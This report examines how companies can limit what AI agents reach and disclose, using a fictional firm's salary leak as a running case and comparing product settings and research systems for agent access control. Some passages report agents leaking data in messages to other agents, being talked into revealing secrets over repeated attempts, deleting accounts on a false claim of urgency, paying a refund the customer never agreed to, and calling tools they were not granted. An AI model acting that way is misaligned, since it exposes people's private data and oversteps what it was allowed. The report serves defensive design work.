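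Researchers tested GPT-4o in two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace. The model solved every task correctly without an earlier user's notes, but with them its output changed in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers deliberately paired these tasks with misleading notes, so everyday rates should be lower. Having a model strip personal conventions from notes before saving them cut contamination from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the hospital databases. The agent for that database also saved program code, which can keep one user's habits even after the explanation is removed.

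These problems largely disappear if the wrong notes never reach the model. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which separate stores or ownership checks blocked disclosure between users. Separation can still allow some sharing. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system that keeps private material away from the model writing shared notes. A planted private fact turned up where it didn't belong in at most 0.02% of the checks.

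### Messages that no person reads

When one agent hands part of a job to another, its message can contain far more information than the final answer does. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to a second agent. It then returned an appointment confirmation that revealed nothing sensitive, so someone who checked only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

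In one study, researchers built 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario held 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. Each of five models ran every scenario once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. The final answer contained something outside the permitted fields in 27.2% of two-agent runs and 43.2% of single-agent runs. But in 68.8% of two-agent runs, the messages between the agents leaked information. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer was clean and the leak was only inside the system.

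Every model leaked more often in internal messages than in final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of final answers and 28.1% of internal messages, and GPT-4o in 17.2% and 76.8%. Internal messages leaked at about the same rate in scenarios with and without an attack, so attacks explain little of the difference.

The researchers count any field the task didn't need as a leak, even if both agents work for the same user and no person ever sees the message. Much of the 68.8% would cause no immediate harm. A leak becomes a disclosure if the second agent has an outbound channel or if the messages go into a log that other staff can open. If Ana's agent asks a company-wide calendar agent to book Lena's return-to-work meeting and attaches the health form, an agent that serves everybody now has Lena's diagnosis. All five models are old and their rates varied widely, so the gap between internal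 and final leakage is a better guide than the exact figures.

In a smaller test of 120 scenarios, software removed fields considered unnecessary from internal messages and memory. Leakage there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the removed data.

### The case for a second layer

A good reason to rely on a model's judgement is that permissions cannot settle some decisions. The manager is allowed to read both the notes on Ethan's code and the notes on his promotion, and to write to Ethan, so no permission can keep the two sets of notes apart within a message. GPT-5 withheld about 89% of the sensitive items in such scenarios. It may have overlooked some of them, but an agent that copied everything it found would have withheld none. Judgement also helps when a permission is wrong. If someone at Brackwell opens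 an HR folder to the whole company by mistake, a model that avoids disclosing a colleague's pay may limit the damage.

The argument against depending on the model is that its failures are hard to predict. The same model can keep a secret in the first round and reveal it by the sixth, or behave differently because a colleague has joined the conversation. Someone who wants the data can also keep trying. Suppose ten unauthorized people each hold a full conversation with the agent, and each succeeds independently at the average rate in Muses-Bench. The chance that at least one gets the data is about 61% with Claude Sonnet 5, 17% with GLM-5.3 and 1% with GPT-5.6-Sol. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and most colleagues wouldn't use the tricks in the test. But if a file store denies access to Dee's account, it will still deny access on her tenth try.

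Better models will weaken this objection, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score of 99.9 might already satisfy a company that looked only at privacy, but it failed to serve four in ten authorized people. When the rule is a plain list, such as "only HR may open salary files", ordinary software can enforce it without turning Ana away, so there is little reason to leave that decision to a model. Likewise, So and colleagues treat owner names as a second layer behind access control, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues call for authorization checks outside the model.

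For Brackwell, that means using permissions to keep salary files away from Ben's agent, and letting the model decide what to include in an email to a recruiter from the information Ben is allowed to see. Brackwell also has to give the model enough context to make that decision. The sales team's memory held "$84,000" with no sign that the figure came from HR or was one person's pay. A note that named Lena and the salary files would have given the model a reason to leave the figure out, although the experiments on naming owners tested passwords, not salaries.

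## How do current enterprise products assign tools to people and agents?

Brackwell can set many of these permissions in software it already pays for. Products for running agents have settings that control who gets which tools, and these settings can apply to things such as a file, a role, an account or a single tool call. All of these products would have trouble with a case like Ana's note, which reached a recruiter through Ben's agent even though neither agent exceeded its permissions.

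### Letting the agent read what its user can open

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses delegated identity, so it searches only material the user is already authorized to open. This limit applies from the first day without anyone at Brackwell choosing a setting.

The drawback is oversharing, which surprised early customers. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls it the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. Its example is a site with HR documents that someone shared with "Everyone except external users", a group that includes all staff.

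The company therefore has to clean up its permissions. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) advises Microsoft's customers to find the riskiest sites, temporarily shield them from Copilot, and then correct who has access. It lists common causes of overly broad access, including public sites, a default sharing option of "everyone", and folders that no longer follow the permissions of the site around them.

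Restricted Content Discovery is a temporary measure that keeps a SharePoint site's files out of company-wide search and Copilot. It is off for every site until an administrator turns it on. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, the setting doesn't change permissions, so anyone with access can still open a file and ask Copilot to summarise it. It doesn't work on OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and on a site with more than 500,000 items the change can take over a week to appear in search. Hiding too many sites also makes Copilot's answers worse.

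Until this summer, Copilot could still show a file from a hidden site if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was closing this gap. Before then, the setting would have appeared to fail for anyone who hid a site and tested it with a file they had just opened.

A stronger setting, restricted access control, limits a site to a named group. Ke and Minasyan explain that people outside the group can't open the site's files, even if someone previously shared a file with them. Microsoft also lets administrators stop people from sharing the site's contents beyond the group. For the HR site, restricting access is better than hiding the site because it fixes the permissions, and Ana can still use Copilot there.

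Someone also has to judge which access is excessive. Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports* describes how administrators can pass this job to the owners of overshared sites. For compliance reasons, IT administrators can't see details of individual files, and the owners know better who needs them. The reviews have to be repeated because people keep adding files, group members and sharing links.

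A perfect clean-up wouldn't have kept Ana's note from reaching Ben's Copilot, because she and Ben both belong in the planning folder and a reviewer would have left them there. If Brackwell had hidden the folder's site, Ben's Copilot wouldn't have found the note in a search, but nobody else could have used Copilot to search the hiring plans either. Hiding the HR site would have kept Ana's agent from finding the salary files, which it needs for her job.

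### Switching connectors on by role

ChatGPT, Claude and Google Workspace let administrators decide which groups of employees can use a tool. This applies Ferraiolo and Kuhn's role-based control to connectors, which ChatGPT calls apps.

OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three separate settings. Role access determines who can use an app. Actions determine what the app can do, such as read files but not change them. Permissions determine how often ChatGPT must ask the user before acting, from every time to never.

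ChatGPT's default app settings depend on the company's plan. A new Enterprise workspace starts with selected apps on, and apps added later are generally off until an administrator enables them. On the cheaper Business plan, apps are on by default, and an administrator can only switch an app on or off for the whole workspace. If Brackwell bought that plan, it couldn't give Ben an outside mail app and withhold it from Ana, though their accounts in the connected systems would still differ.

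A supplier can also add new actions to an app that a company has already approved. For many apps, an Enterprise administrator can choose whether to allow all new actions, only new read-only ones, or none. Choosing none follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Claude's Enterprise plan has three levels for each tool: blocked, needs approval and always allow. An employee can hold several roles, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, combines them by taking the most permissive level. It then compares the result with a company-wide policy and takes the stricter of the two. If *O*(*t*) is the company's policy for tool *t* and *R*ᵢ(*t*) is the level in the employee's *i*th role, the employee's ceiling is

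*C*(*t*) = min(*O*(*t*), maxᵢ *R*ᵢ(*t*))

Suppose Brackwell requires approval for sending external mail. Ben's all-staff role blocks the mail tool, but his sales role always allows it. The more permissive role takes precedence, but the company policy then restricts "always allow" to "needs approval", so Ben has to approve each message. He can make his own setting stricter but not looser.

Taking the maximum can break Brackwell's main rule that agents with HR data get no web access. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* recommends giving everyone a basic role with common features such as web search and memory, then adding roles for particular teams. If Brackwell did this, Ana would get web search from the basic role, and no setting in her HR role could remove it. To keep its rule, Brackwell would have to leave web search out of the basic role and grant it separately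 to people like Ben. Administrators can check the result in Claude by viewing an employee's combined permissions and the role that grants each one.

OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's ordinary roles add up in the same way. But OpenAI also offers a role type called Lockdown Mode, which can restrict live web search and other network features even when another role allows them. For Ana, this is safer than relying on every role she ever holds to exclude web access.

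When Anthropic turns on connector permissions for a Claude customer, every existing custom role starts at "always allow" for all connectors, so nobody loses access. Roles created later start at "needs approval". The permissions apply only to employees whose account type is "Custom", and everyone else sees every connector the company has enabled. If Brackwell writes roles but never moves anyone onto them, the roles will have no effect.

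Gemini, Google's assistant, is on by default in services such as Gmail and Drive. Administrators can turn it off for a department or a group, but Google notes that turning it off in one service doesn't stop it from using that service's data elsewhere. If Brackwell turned Gemini off in Drive for the HR department, Ana could still ask Gemini in Gmail about a salary file stored in Drive. An administrator could easily mistake this setting, which controls where Gemini appears, for a limit on what it can read.

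None of these role settings would have caught Ana's note unless Brackwell gave up something useful. Ben's role should include external mail and the planning folder. Claude lets a company block single tools, so Brackwell could let Ana's HR agent search files but not save them. That would have kept the note out of the planning folder, but it would also have prevented the agent from saving a pay letter in HR's own folder, because the block applies to every folder.

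### Choosing the account behind a shared agent

Whose access a shared agent uses is decided separately from roles. In ChatGPT, the person who builds the agent chooses an end-user account or an agent-owned account for each app. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in, and the agent acts with that person's access. With an agent-owned account, everyone uses one shared connection.

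OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends that a shared connection use a service account, which belongs to no individual and so gives the agent its own identity. But a builder may be able to sign in with a personal account, and then everyone who uses the agent has the builder's credentials. ChatGPT labels both arrangements "agent-owned", so Brackwell can't tell from the label whether Chen's pump agent runs on a limited service account or Chen's personal account.

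Workspace agents were off at launch for Enterprise customers. Administrators decide which roles may run agents, build them, publish them, and publish them with agent-owned connections. Brackwell could let Chen publish agents, but not with agent-owned connections. Dee would then have to sign in as herself to ask about a pump.

This doesn't work in Slack, the workplace chat service. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack can't pause a run while each user signs in, so agents there generally rely on shared connections. If Ana, Ben and Dee are in a channel with such an agent, all three can reach whatever the shared account can open. Brackwell can still apply the rule for group channels by hand, but it must remember to reduce the account's access to files when someone new joins.

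The approval settings for ordinary chats don't carry over to shared agents either. The builder chooses each agent's approval settings. By default, the agent must ask before it changes or sends anything, but the builder can turn off this requirement for some apps.

Builders can also add constraints on what the agent may request by describing them in plain language, such as sending mail only to one domain. ChatGPT then drafts a rule for them to review. OpenAI warns that a constraint doesn't filter the results of a request. A rule against searching mail for the word "confidential" wouldn't stop a search for "budget" from returning a confidential email.

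A constraint that let Ben's agent write only to customers' domains would have blocked the email to the recruiter, and Ben would have had to write it himself. But the same constraint would allow Lena's salary to reach Northgate, since Northgate is a customer.

The choice of account makes no difference to Ana's note, because Ben himself has access to the planning folder. ChatGPT would have blocked one of the longer routes, because it keeps an agent's memory separate for each user. A colleague's saved meeting summary wouldn't have reached Ben. In Slack, however, everyone in a channel shares the agent's memory.

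### Keeping labelled files out

When someone moves a file, its sensitivity label stays with it, so a rule based on labels can work even if folder permissions are wrong. Brackwell could label its salary files "HR confidential" and have an administrator write a data loss prevention rule for that label. Microsoft says changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

Copilot then leaves the file's contents out of its answers but can still cite the file as a source, so a title such as "Lena sick leave" could reveal something. The rule also doesn't cover calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025. It had covered files only in Microsoft's two online file stores, but Microsoft's *MC1234661* (2026) announced an extension to labelled Office files in every location, including an employee's own computer. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage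 locations* (2026) gave June as the expected completion date.

A separate kind of rule detects sensitive information in what the user types, such as a passport or card number. It can stop Copilot from answering, or only from sending the prompt to a web search. It doesn't scan files uploaded with the prompt. Card numbers have a recognizable format, but "$84,000" could be a salary or the price of a pump, so such a rule would be little use against a leaked salary.

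Other products support the same labels to varying degrees. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can exclude labelled files in SharePoint (Microsoft's online file store) and labelled messages in Outlook. The Outlook setting doesn't check labels inside attachments, and OpenAI offers no label exclusions for Google Drive. A company that uses several assistants therefore has to set up the rule in each one, and what the rule fails to exclude will differ between them.

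Of the settings described so far, labels come closest to stopping Ana's note. A rule that covered everyone would have prevented Ana's agent from reading the salary files, which is safe but leaves her without its help. A label that encrypts files can distinguish between people, because Microsoft lets Copilot summarise an encrypted file only if the user has the right to extract its contents. Brackwell could give this right only to HR staff, so that Ana's agent could use the salary files and Ben's could not.

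When Copilot creates a document from labelled sources, the new document inherits the highest-priority label and its encryption, where the software supports this. Ana's note would have had an HR label when it reached the planning folder, so Ben's agent couldn't have read it. This resembles Denning's rule for combined data, except that the new document keeps only one label. A report based on salary and legal files may therefore lose the restrictions of the lower-priority label.

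Inheritance can also fail. Microsoft says a document doesn't inherit a label that the company hasn't published to the user. If Ana read the figure in a chat and typed it into a note herself, the note wouldn't inherit the label because Copilot didn't create it. Even when a label is correct, software can mishandle it, as when Copilot processed confidential mail it should have ignored.

### Three layers in Amazon's guidance

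For companies that build agents on its cloud, AWS offers advice on where to put each limit and tools to enforce it. It describes limits at three layers, which correspond closely to the capability ceiling (C), the task's needs (T) and the user's rights (U) in U ∩ C ∩ T.

The *service* layer limits the account that the agent's program runs under. A permission boundary on that account sets a maximum that still holds if someone later gives the agent a broader policy. The *transaction* layer limits a single run by giving the agent temporary credentials that cover only the current operation. The *user* layer applies the employee's own limits, using the identity sent with the call.

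For Ben's update to Northgate, the service account would allow sales agents to read customer records and send mail but never to issue refunds. The credentials for this run would give access only to Northgate's record. The customer database would then check that Ben may see that record. The company still has to write software that works out which credentials each run needs, and an error in that software would either stop the agent partway or give it too much access.

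AWS also has a tool that reads logs of what an agent has used and proposes a narrower policy. This is a practical way to remove permissions nobody needs, but an agent may have been using permissions it shouldn't have. If Ana's agent had been saving notes in the planning folder for months, the tool might propose keeping that permission because it was used regularly.

A gateway can also check every tool call before it runs. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends this because someone can get a model to ignore instructions in its prompt. The gateway refuses a call unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. Brackwell could therefore forbid web access for HR staff with one rule, without the problem in Claude's roles.

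The rules can depend on the user's role, the details of the call and circumstances such as the time of day. In an example from AWS, clinicians may reschedule appointments only for their own patients. A company can first run its rules in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them, which would show Brackwell how much legitimate work a new rule would block. For calls that change data, send email or move money, AWS advises making the agent wait for a person's approval and planning for what happens if nobody replies.

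Because these rules can depend on a call's details, they can stop Ana's note more precisely than a block on a whole tool. Brackwell could forbid agents working for HR staff from saving files outside HR's folders. Ana's agent could still save pay letters in the right place, but the gateway would stop it from writing to the planning folder. The rule resembles Brewer and Nash's limit on writing. It would also block a harmless note about the date of the next hiring meeting, and it works only if every tool that Ana's agent can write with goes through the gateway.

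### Signing in to connectors

All these controls depend on the company knowing which connectors its agents use. The Model Context Protocol makes connectors easy to add, so businesses have begun to manage sign-in centrally and keep lists of approved connectors.

In Claude, an owner or an administrator with the right permission adds connectors for the company and then chooses how employees sign in. Employees can either connect with their own accounts, which is called individual sign-in, or be connected automatically through the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins, which is called managed authorization. If a connector has both options on, Claude tries managed authorization first and lets the employee sign in individually if that fails. A company that wants every connection to go through its identity provider therefore needs to leave individual sign-in off.

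AWS's gateway does a similar job for agents that a company builds itself. It works with the company's login service and accepts requests only from applications on an approved list. ChatGPT lets administrators and authorized employees add their own MCP connectors, subject to company policy, but OpenAI doesn't verify these connectors and advises companies to add only those they know and trust. When Brackwell approves a connector, it knows which supplier it is dealing with, but that supplier may still have a fault like Asana's.

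Employees can also connect a work account to a private assistant, as the Vercel employee did. ChatGPT has two settings for this problem. One limits which accounts employees can connect inside the company's workspace, but it allows every email domain until an administrator lists the allowed ones. The other prevents people from connecting company accounts to ChatGPT workspaces outside the company. OpenAI turns on this second setting only for Enterprise organisations that request it, and existing connections stay in place. It wouldn't have helped Vercel, whose employee had used a non-OpenAI product.

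Central sign-on wouldn't have stopped Ana's note, because Ana and Ben used connectors that Brackwell had approved and accounts that belonged to them.

### Comparing the settings

The table gives the result for each pattern, with Ana and Ben's leak in the last column. With default settings, none of the products would have prevented the leak and still let both agents do their jobs.

| Pattern | What the administrator sets | Default | What it stops | Would it stop Ana's note? |
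|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own file access (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Sites to hide or restrict | Copilot can search whatever the user may open | Reading files the user can't open | No, because Ben may open the planning folder |
| Tools by role (ChatGPT, Claude, Google Workspace) | Tools for each role or group, often with approval levels | ChatGPT Enterprise: most later apps off. ChatGPT Business and Gemini: on. Claude: new roles need approval | Using a tool outside the role | Only by blocking Ana's agent from saving files anywhere |
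| Choice of account (ChatGPT workspace agents) | Who may publish agents with shared connections | Off at launch for Enterprise; changes need approval | Borrowing the builder's access, if each user signs in | No, though a limit on recipients would stop Ben's email |
| Sensitivity labels (Copilot, ChatGPT) | Labels the assistant may not read | An administrator must write the rule | Use of labelled contents | Yes, if the note inherits an encrypted HR label |
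| Layered limits (AWS) | Limits on service, transaction and user, plus rules for each call | Gateway rules refuse anything not permitted | Calls outside the rules | Yes, if a rule keeps HR agents from writing outside HR folders |
| Central sign-on and approved connectors (Claude, ChatGPT, AWS) | Connectors, accounts and login method | ChatGPT accepts accounts from any email domain | Unapproved connectors and accounts | No, because both connectors were approved |

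The settings that would work all restrict what happens to HR data after Ana's agent has read it, either by marking the copy or by limiting where the agent can put it. They take the most effort, since Brackwell has to label its files correctly or write rules about its own folders. Switching connectors on by role takes an afternoon, which may be why a company would start there, but it leaves the planning folder open to both agents.

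### What companies report doing

Many companies seem to have skipped basic preparation before deploying AI tools. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, sponsored the survey. Only 43% of respondents said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions and oversharing before deploying AI tools on their Microsoft 365 data. 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9% let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it.

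The same survey suggests that a review would involve a lot of work. In 41% of organisations, some SharePoint sites were open to all staff without restriction, and 47% named sites and groups without an owner as a key concern. Microsoft's plan is to have site owners review access, so somebody has to find an owner for each site without one before the review can begin.

Human approval has become less common too. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, covers a survey of 1,100 people who make decisions about IT and security. Of these, 70% reported that AI may now take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, the lowest share for any option. Zorz quotes an executive at Illumio, a security company, who blames the difficulty of deciding what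 a new agent needs. He says companies plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, but seldom do.

Security companies have an interest in these results, since customers who feel unprepared are more likely to buy their products. Terms such as "thorough review" are also vague enough that two similar companies could give different answers. In Syskit's survey, 90% of respondents had experienced or suspected an incident linked to bad settings or excessive access in the past two years, but only 39% had confirmed one. The 39% figure is better evidence of actual harm.

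Comparing answers from the same people is more useful, because an unusual sample would affect both answers. In Syskit's survey, 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a full access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or more. The delay suggests that the knowledge isn't readily available, though it doesn't prove that people lack it. In the survey Zorz covers, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, while 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. If Lena's salary leaked at a company without that ability, investigators might not be able to trace how it happened.

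Employees are building agents as well. Tilo reports that 64% of the more than 1,100 full-time workers in a September 2026 survey had tried to build one, and 95% of those had succeeded. Of the successful builders, 49% said their agent could reach employee or HR data. Clutch, which sponsored the survey, runs a directory of business service providers, so it has less to gain from alarm about security than Syskit does.

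Taken at face value, these figures mean that about 30% of the workers surveyed had built an agent with access to HR data (0.64 × 0.95 × 0.49). At Brackwell that would be around 300 people, far more than work in HR. The survey may have attracted people keen on AI, and some may have counted their own payslips or holiday records as HR data. Even a tenth of that number would mean 30 such agents at Brackwell, and its administrators might not know about all of them. Anthropic notes that Claude's role permissions don't cover connectors that employees run on their own computers, so an agent that uses one could bypass Brackwell's roles.

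## Which technical controls hold when the agent chooses its own steps?

An agent given a list of tools still decides how to use them as it works, so a company needs checks that also cover tool calls nobody foresaw. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of software frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks let a builder choose an agent's tools but don't check by default whether each call is authorized.

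Researchers put access checks outside the model, where nothing the agent reads or decides can switch them off. Their systems control which tools a role can use, which permissions a task gets, which resource a call can access, or where data can go. Because a check that refused every call would be safe but useless, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a control prevents.

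### Tools unlocked by role

Skilder is a server that stands between an agent and a company's tools. It works in five steps:

1. The company decides which roles the agent may take on in this session.
2. The agent gets a short catalogue of those roles, but no business tools yet.
3. The agent picks a role, and Skilder returns the role's instructions and unlocks its tools.
4. The agent passes each tool call to Skilder, which runs it only if the tool belongs to an unlocked role and the call respects any limits, such as a maximum refund.
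5. If the work moves into another area, the agent can pick a second role from the catalogue, and the log records the change.

At Brackwell, the catalogue for Ben's agent could include sales and deliveries but not HR. No chat message could then give the agent access to the salary files.

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's design on 13 customer-service tasks with six models. They compared it with a flat list, where the model sees every tool from the start, and with a coordinator that hands work to specialised agents. The table shows the share of runs that passed.

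| Kind of task | Flat list | Specialised agents | Skilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling improper or risky requests (4 tasks) | 31.3% | 96.7% | 90.4% |
| Following a company procedure (3 tasks) | 68.9% | 33.3% | 68.9% |
| Moving between areas (2 tasks) | 75.0% | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary support work (4 tasks) | 95.4% | 87.9% | 82.5% |

The flat list's 31.3% partly reflects how the runs were scored. In one task, it failed every run because administrator tools were visible, regardless of what the model did with them. If scoring had considered only the model's behaviour, the flat list would have passed about 46% of the runs in that row.

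In that task, a user claims that a manager has approved deleting some accounts and says it's urgent. The agent with the flat list took a destructive action in 23 of 60 runs. The specialised agents did so in three, and the agent with Skilder in none. But the specialised agents also took no destructive actions once the researchers removed the administrator specialist. The protection came from keeping the administrator tools out of reach, which a company can do without Skilder.

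In another test, a user asked for a $1,200 refund when the role's limit was $500. No refund above $500 went through Skilder, but in nine of 60 runs the agent paid $500 without the customer agreeing to the smaller amount, so the limit reduced the size of the mistake but didn't prevent it. A third test required the agent to offer two other remedies before any refund. A rule enforcing that order stopped every early refund, both in Skilder and in an ordinary gateway placed in front of the flat list. The agent completed 27 of 30 runs with the gateway and 24 with Skilder.

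Skilder did somewhat worse than the flat list on ordinary work, passing 198 of 240 runs against 229. Most of the gap came from two models, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, which often failed to pick up a role properly. Without them the score was 157 of 160 against 159, so the difference should be small for a company that uses capable models. No forbidden call got past the check in any run. That supports the design, but the test used a simulated version of the check and invented data, so it can't reveal holes in the product. The design also assumes that every tool call goes through the server. If Ben's agent has another way into the customer database, Skilder's roles don't restrict it there.

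*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports on a related system in use at Microsoft, where it controls more than 20 agents that help run a data-centre network. The team that owns each tool writes the rules for it. Other teams then define roles that span several tools, such as one that permits reading network maps for three data centres and viewing devices and workflows. For each call, the system checks access to the platform, the tool, the function and the particular values, and then checks the circumstances, such as whether there is an active incident.

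In eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorized changes, and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to exceed permissions. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, about one a day at the reported daily rate of 450. There were no unauthorized changes largely because of a strict rule that agents can't directly change the core platform or network devices. An agent that finds a fault has to hand the repair to a fixed procedure that people have reviewed. Agents regularly tried to call tools they hadn't been given, because the models hallucinated capabilities.

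Malik and colleagues concede that their rules for individual agents don't fully cover cases where one agent's output feeds another. Skilder has the same gap. Ana's and Ben's roles both rightly include the planning folder, so Skilder would allow every call that carries Lena's salary from one agent to the other.

### Permissions fitted to the task

A role covers everything Ben might do in a month, and a single request needs much less. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes narrowing the role in two further stages. The system first looks up the department's ceiling, *C*. A classifier, which is a separate model that the agent can't influence directly, then reads the user's request and predicts the permissions it needs, *T̂*. It grants risky permissions only when it is very confident. Finally, a filter *F* removes forbidden combinations, so the agent receives

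*F*(*C* ∩ *T̂*)

The filter checks permissions in combination, while the overlap of user, ceiling and task checks each one separately. Noyan's example policy forbids an agent to hold database access alongside external mail or web requests. If Ben asks his agent to look up Northgate's orders in the database and email the buyer, his role and the task both allow each step, but the filter removes the mail tool. The agent can draft the message, but Ben has to send it.

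The filter also limits the damage if someone fools the classifier, for instance by planting a sentence in the request. The agent could still receive only tools its department allows, and no forbidden combination of them.

Noyan has not yet tested whether the design blocks misuse or how many tasks it would interrupt. The paper provides data for training the classifier. A language model wrote 600 requests for an invented software company and then, in a separate pass, marked which of 15 permissions each one needed. Noyan alone checked 60 of them and settled the disagreements. After that, the model's list was exactly right for 85% of the requests, but it had missed 4.4% of the permissions that tasks needed, so an agent given those lists would sometimes have stopped halfway through a job. The true error rate could be higher because no one else checked the lists.

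The exercise also exposed mistakes in the ceilings. In the first version, a plausible request needed something its department couldn't have in 46 cases. Engineers, for example, weren't allowed to read email. Revising the ceilings and the policy cut the number of cases to three. Brackwell could run the same exercise on its own employees' requests before it enforces anything.

The classifier's main weakness is that it reads only the opening request, so it can't account for something the agent discovers it needs partway through, such as the old contract behind Northgate's discount.

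MiniScope fits permissions to a plan instead. Once the agent has proposed its calls, MiniScope works out which OAuth scopes include which others and chooses a set that covers the plan at the lowest cost. A basic version of the problem sets *x*(*s*) to 1 if the system grants scope *s* and to 0 otherwise, gives each scope a cost *c*(*s*), and minimises

Σ *c*(*s*) · *x*(*s*)

on the condition that at least one granted scope permits each call. Zhou and Zhang add that MiniScope keeps reusable credentials away from the agent and cancels a session's tokens if the user withdraws the permission behind them.

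"Lowest cost" may not identify a single best set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their solution is unique. Suppose Ben's agent could find a buyer's address through either his contacts or his sent mail. Neither scope includes the other, so the choice depends on which one somebody rated more sensitive. MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given, so the agent gets the permissions its plan requires even if the plan is needlessly intrusive.

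*Progent* (2025) describes rules that apply to the details of each tool call. A model turns the user's request into a policy, such as "send mail only to Northgate's buyer", and ordinary software checks every call against it. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. A logic solver then determines whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the change needs approval. For example, if Northgate's file contained an instruction to copy a second address, the agent couldn't follow it without approval, because the old policy allows mail only to the buyer.

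This suits plans that change partway through, but it assumes that the first policy was right. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, goes further and treats a request as authorizing only the specific operations it implies, such as one transfer of $100 to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that ordinary requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may ask for more than the user meant. Ben's request to "tell the recruiter roughly what we pay", for example, implies reading something about pay and sending one email, so a policy that follows his words could allow everything his agent did with Lena's salary.

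### Checks at the resource

A rule that restricts one tool can miss another that reaches the same data. Sharma and Grossman's AC4A system attaches permissions to resources rather than to tools. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might have years at the top, then months, then days. A permission allows an action at one place in the tree and everywhere below it, so permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month.

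When the agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent already has, one at a time. If *R*₀ is the set of needed resources and *H*ᵢ is the *i*th grant for the same action, then

*R*ᵢ = the part of *R*ᵢ₋₁ that *H*ᵢ doesn't cover

and the call goes ahead only if nothing remains after the last grant. Suppose Ana's agent may write anywhere under HR. When it saves a pay letter in an HR folder, the grant covers the whole need. When it tries to save a note in the planning folder, which is in another branch of the tree, the need remains and AC4A refuses.

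The same permissions apply when an agent uses a website. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A hides the parts it may not see or use. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read June in Outlook's calendar could see June but not July, and it couldn't add an event on June 29. Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A on a simple game and on booking a flight. These case studies show that the checks work in both settings, but they don't measure how many ordinary tasks would fail.

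AC4A depends on a correct description of what each call touches. If a calendar's developer says a function reads only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit. Descriptions of websites are more fragile because a change in layout can break them. AC4A also leaves visible any part of a page that matches no rule, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access until someone grants it. Sharma and Grossman call the work of writing and maintaining these descriptions the system's most significant practical limitation.

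Tools can change as well. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. They suggest *effect contracts*, which describe what a tool may read, send and alter. A company would compare the contract with its policy whenever the supplier releases a new version of the tool.

#### Two ways into the same memory

Shared memory also needs checks at the resource, because many agents read and write to it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of the researchers had built. Every entry has a scope, such as one agent, one group of agents or the whole company. An agent's results may include only entries whose scope the agent has the right to see.

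Researchers set up four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for the group and one for itself, and then every agent searched for all eight secrets. In 164 of the 192 searches, the agent had no right to the secret, but search returned it in 72 of those (43.9%). Search also failed to return the secret in four of the 28 searches where the agent was entitled to it.

The 43.9% comes from searches that used a company-wide key and gave the agent's group as a filter. The failure was in the filter rather than in a restricted login, so the figure isn't a general leak rate. In another test, agents outside the group ran 80 searches for its facts and found none. The 43.9% still matters to a company that relies on such a filter, because a filter that works in one test may fail in another.

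Agents could also skip the search and fetch an entry directly by its identifier. The researchers tested this with an agent that had its own login and was restricted to its own group. MemClaw recognised the agent but ignored its restriction and returned another group's entry, because the code for direct fetches checked only that the entry belonged to the same customer company. The operators fixed the flaw a day after the measurements. In a retest, restricted agents failed in all 36 attempts to read another group's entries, while agents with permission to read across groups succeeded in all 36.

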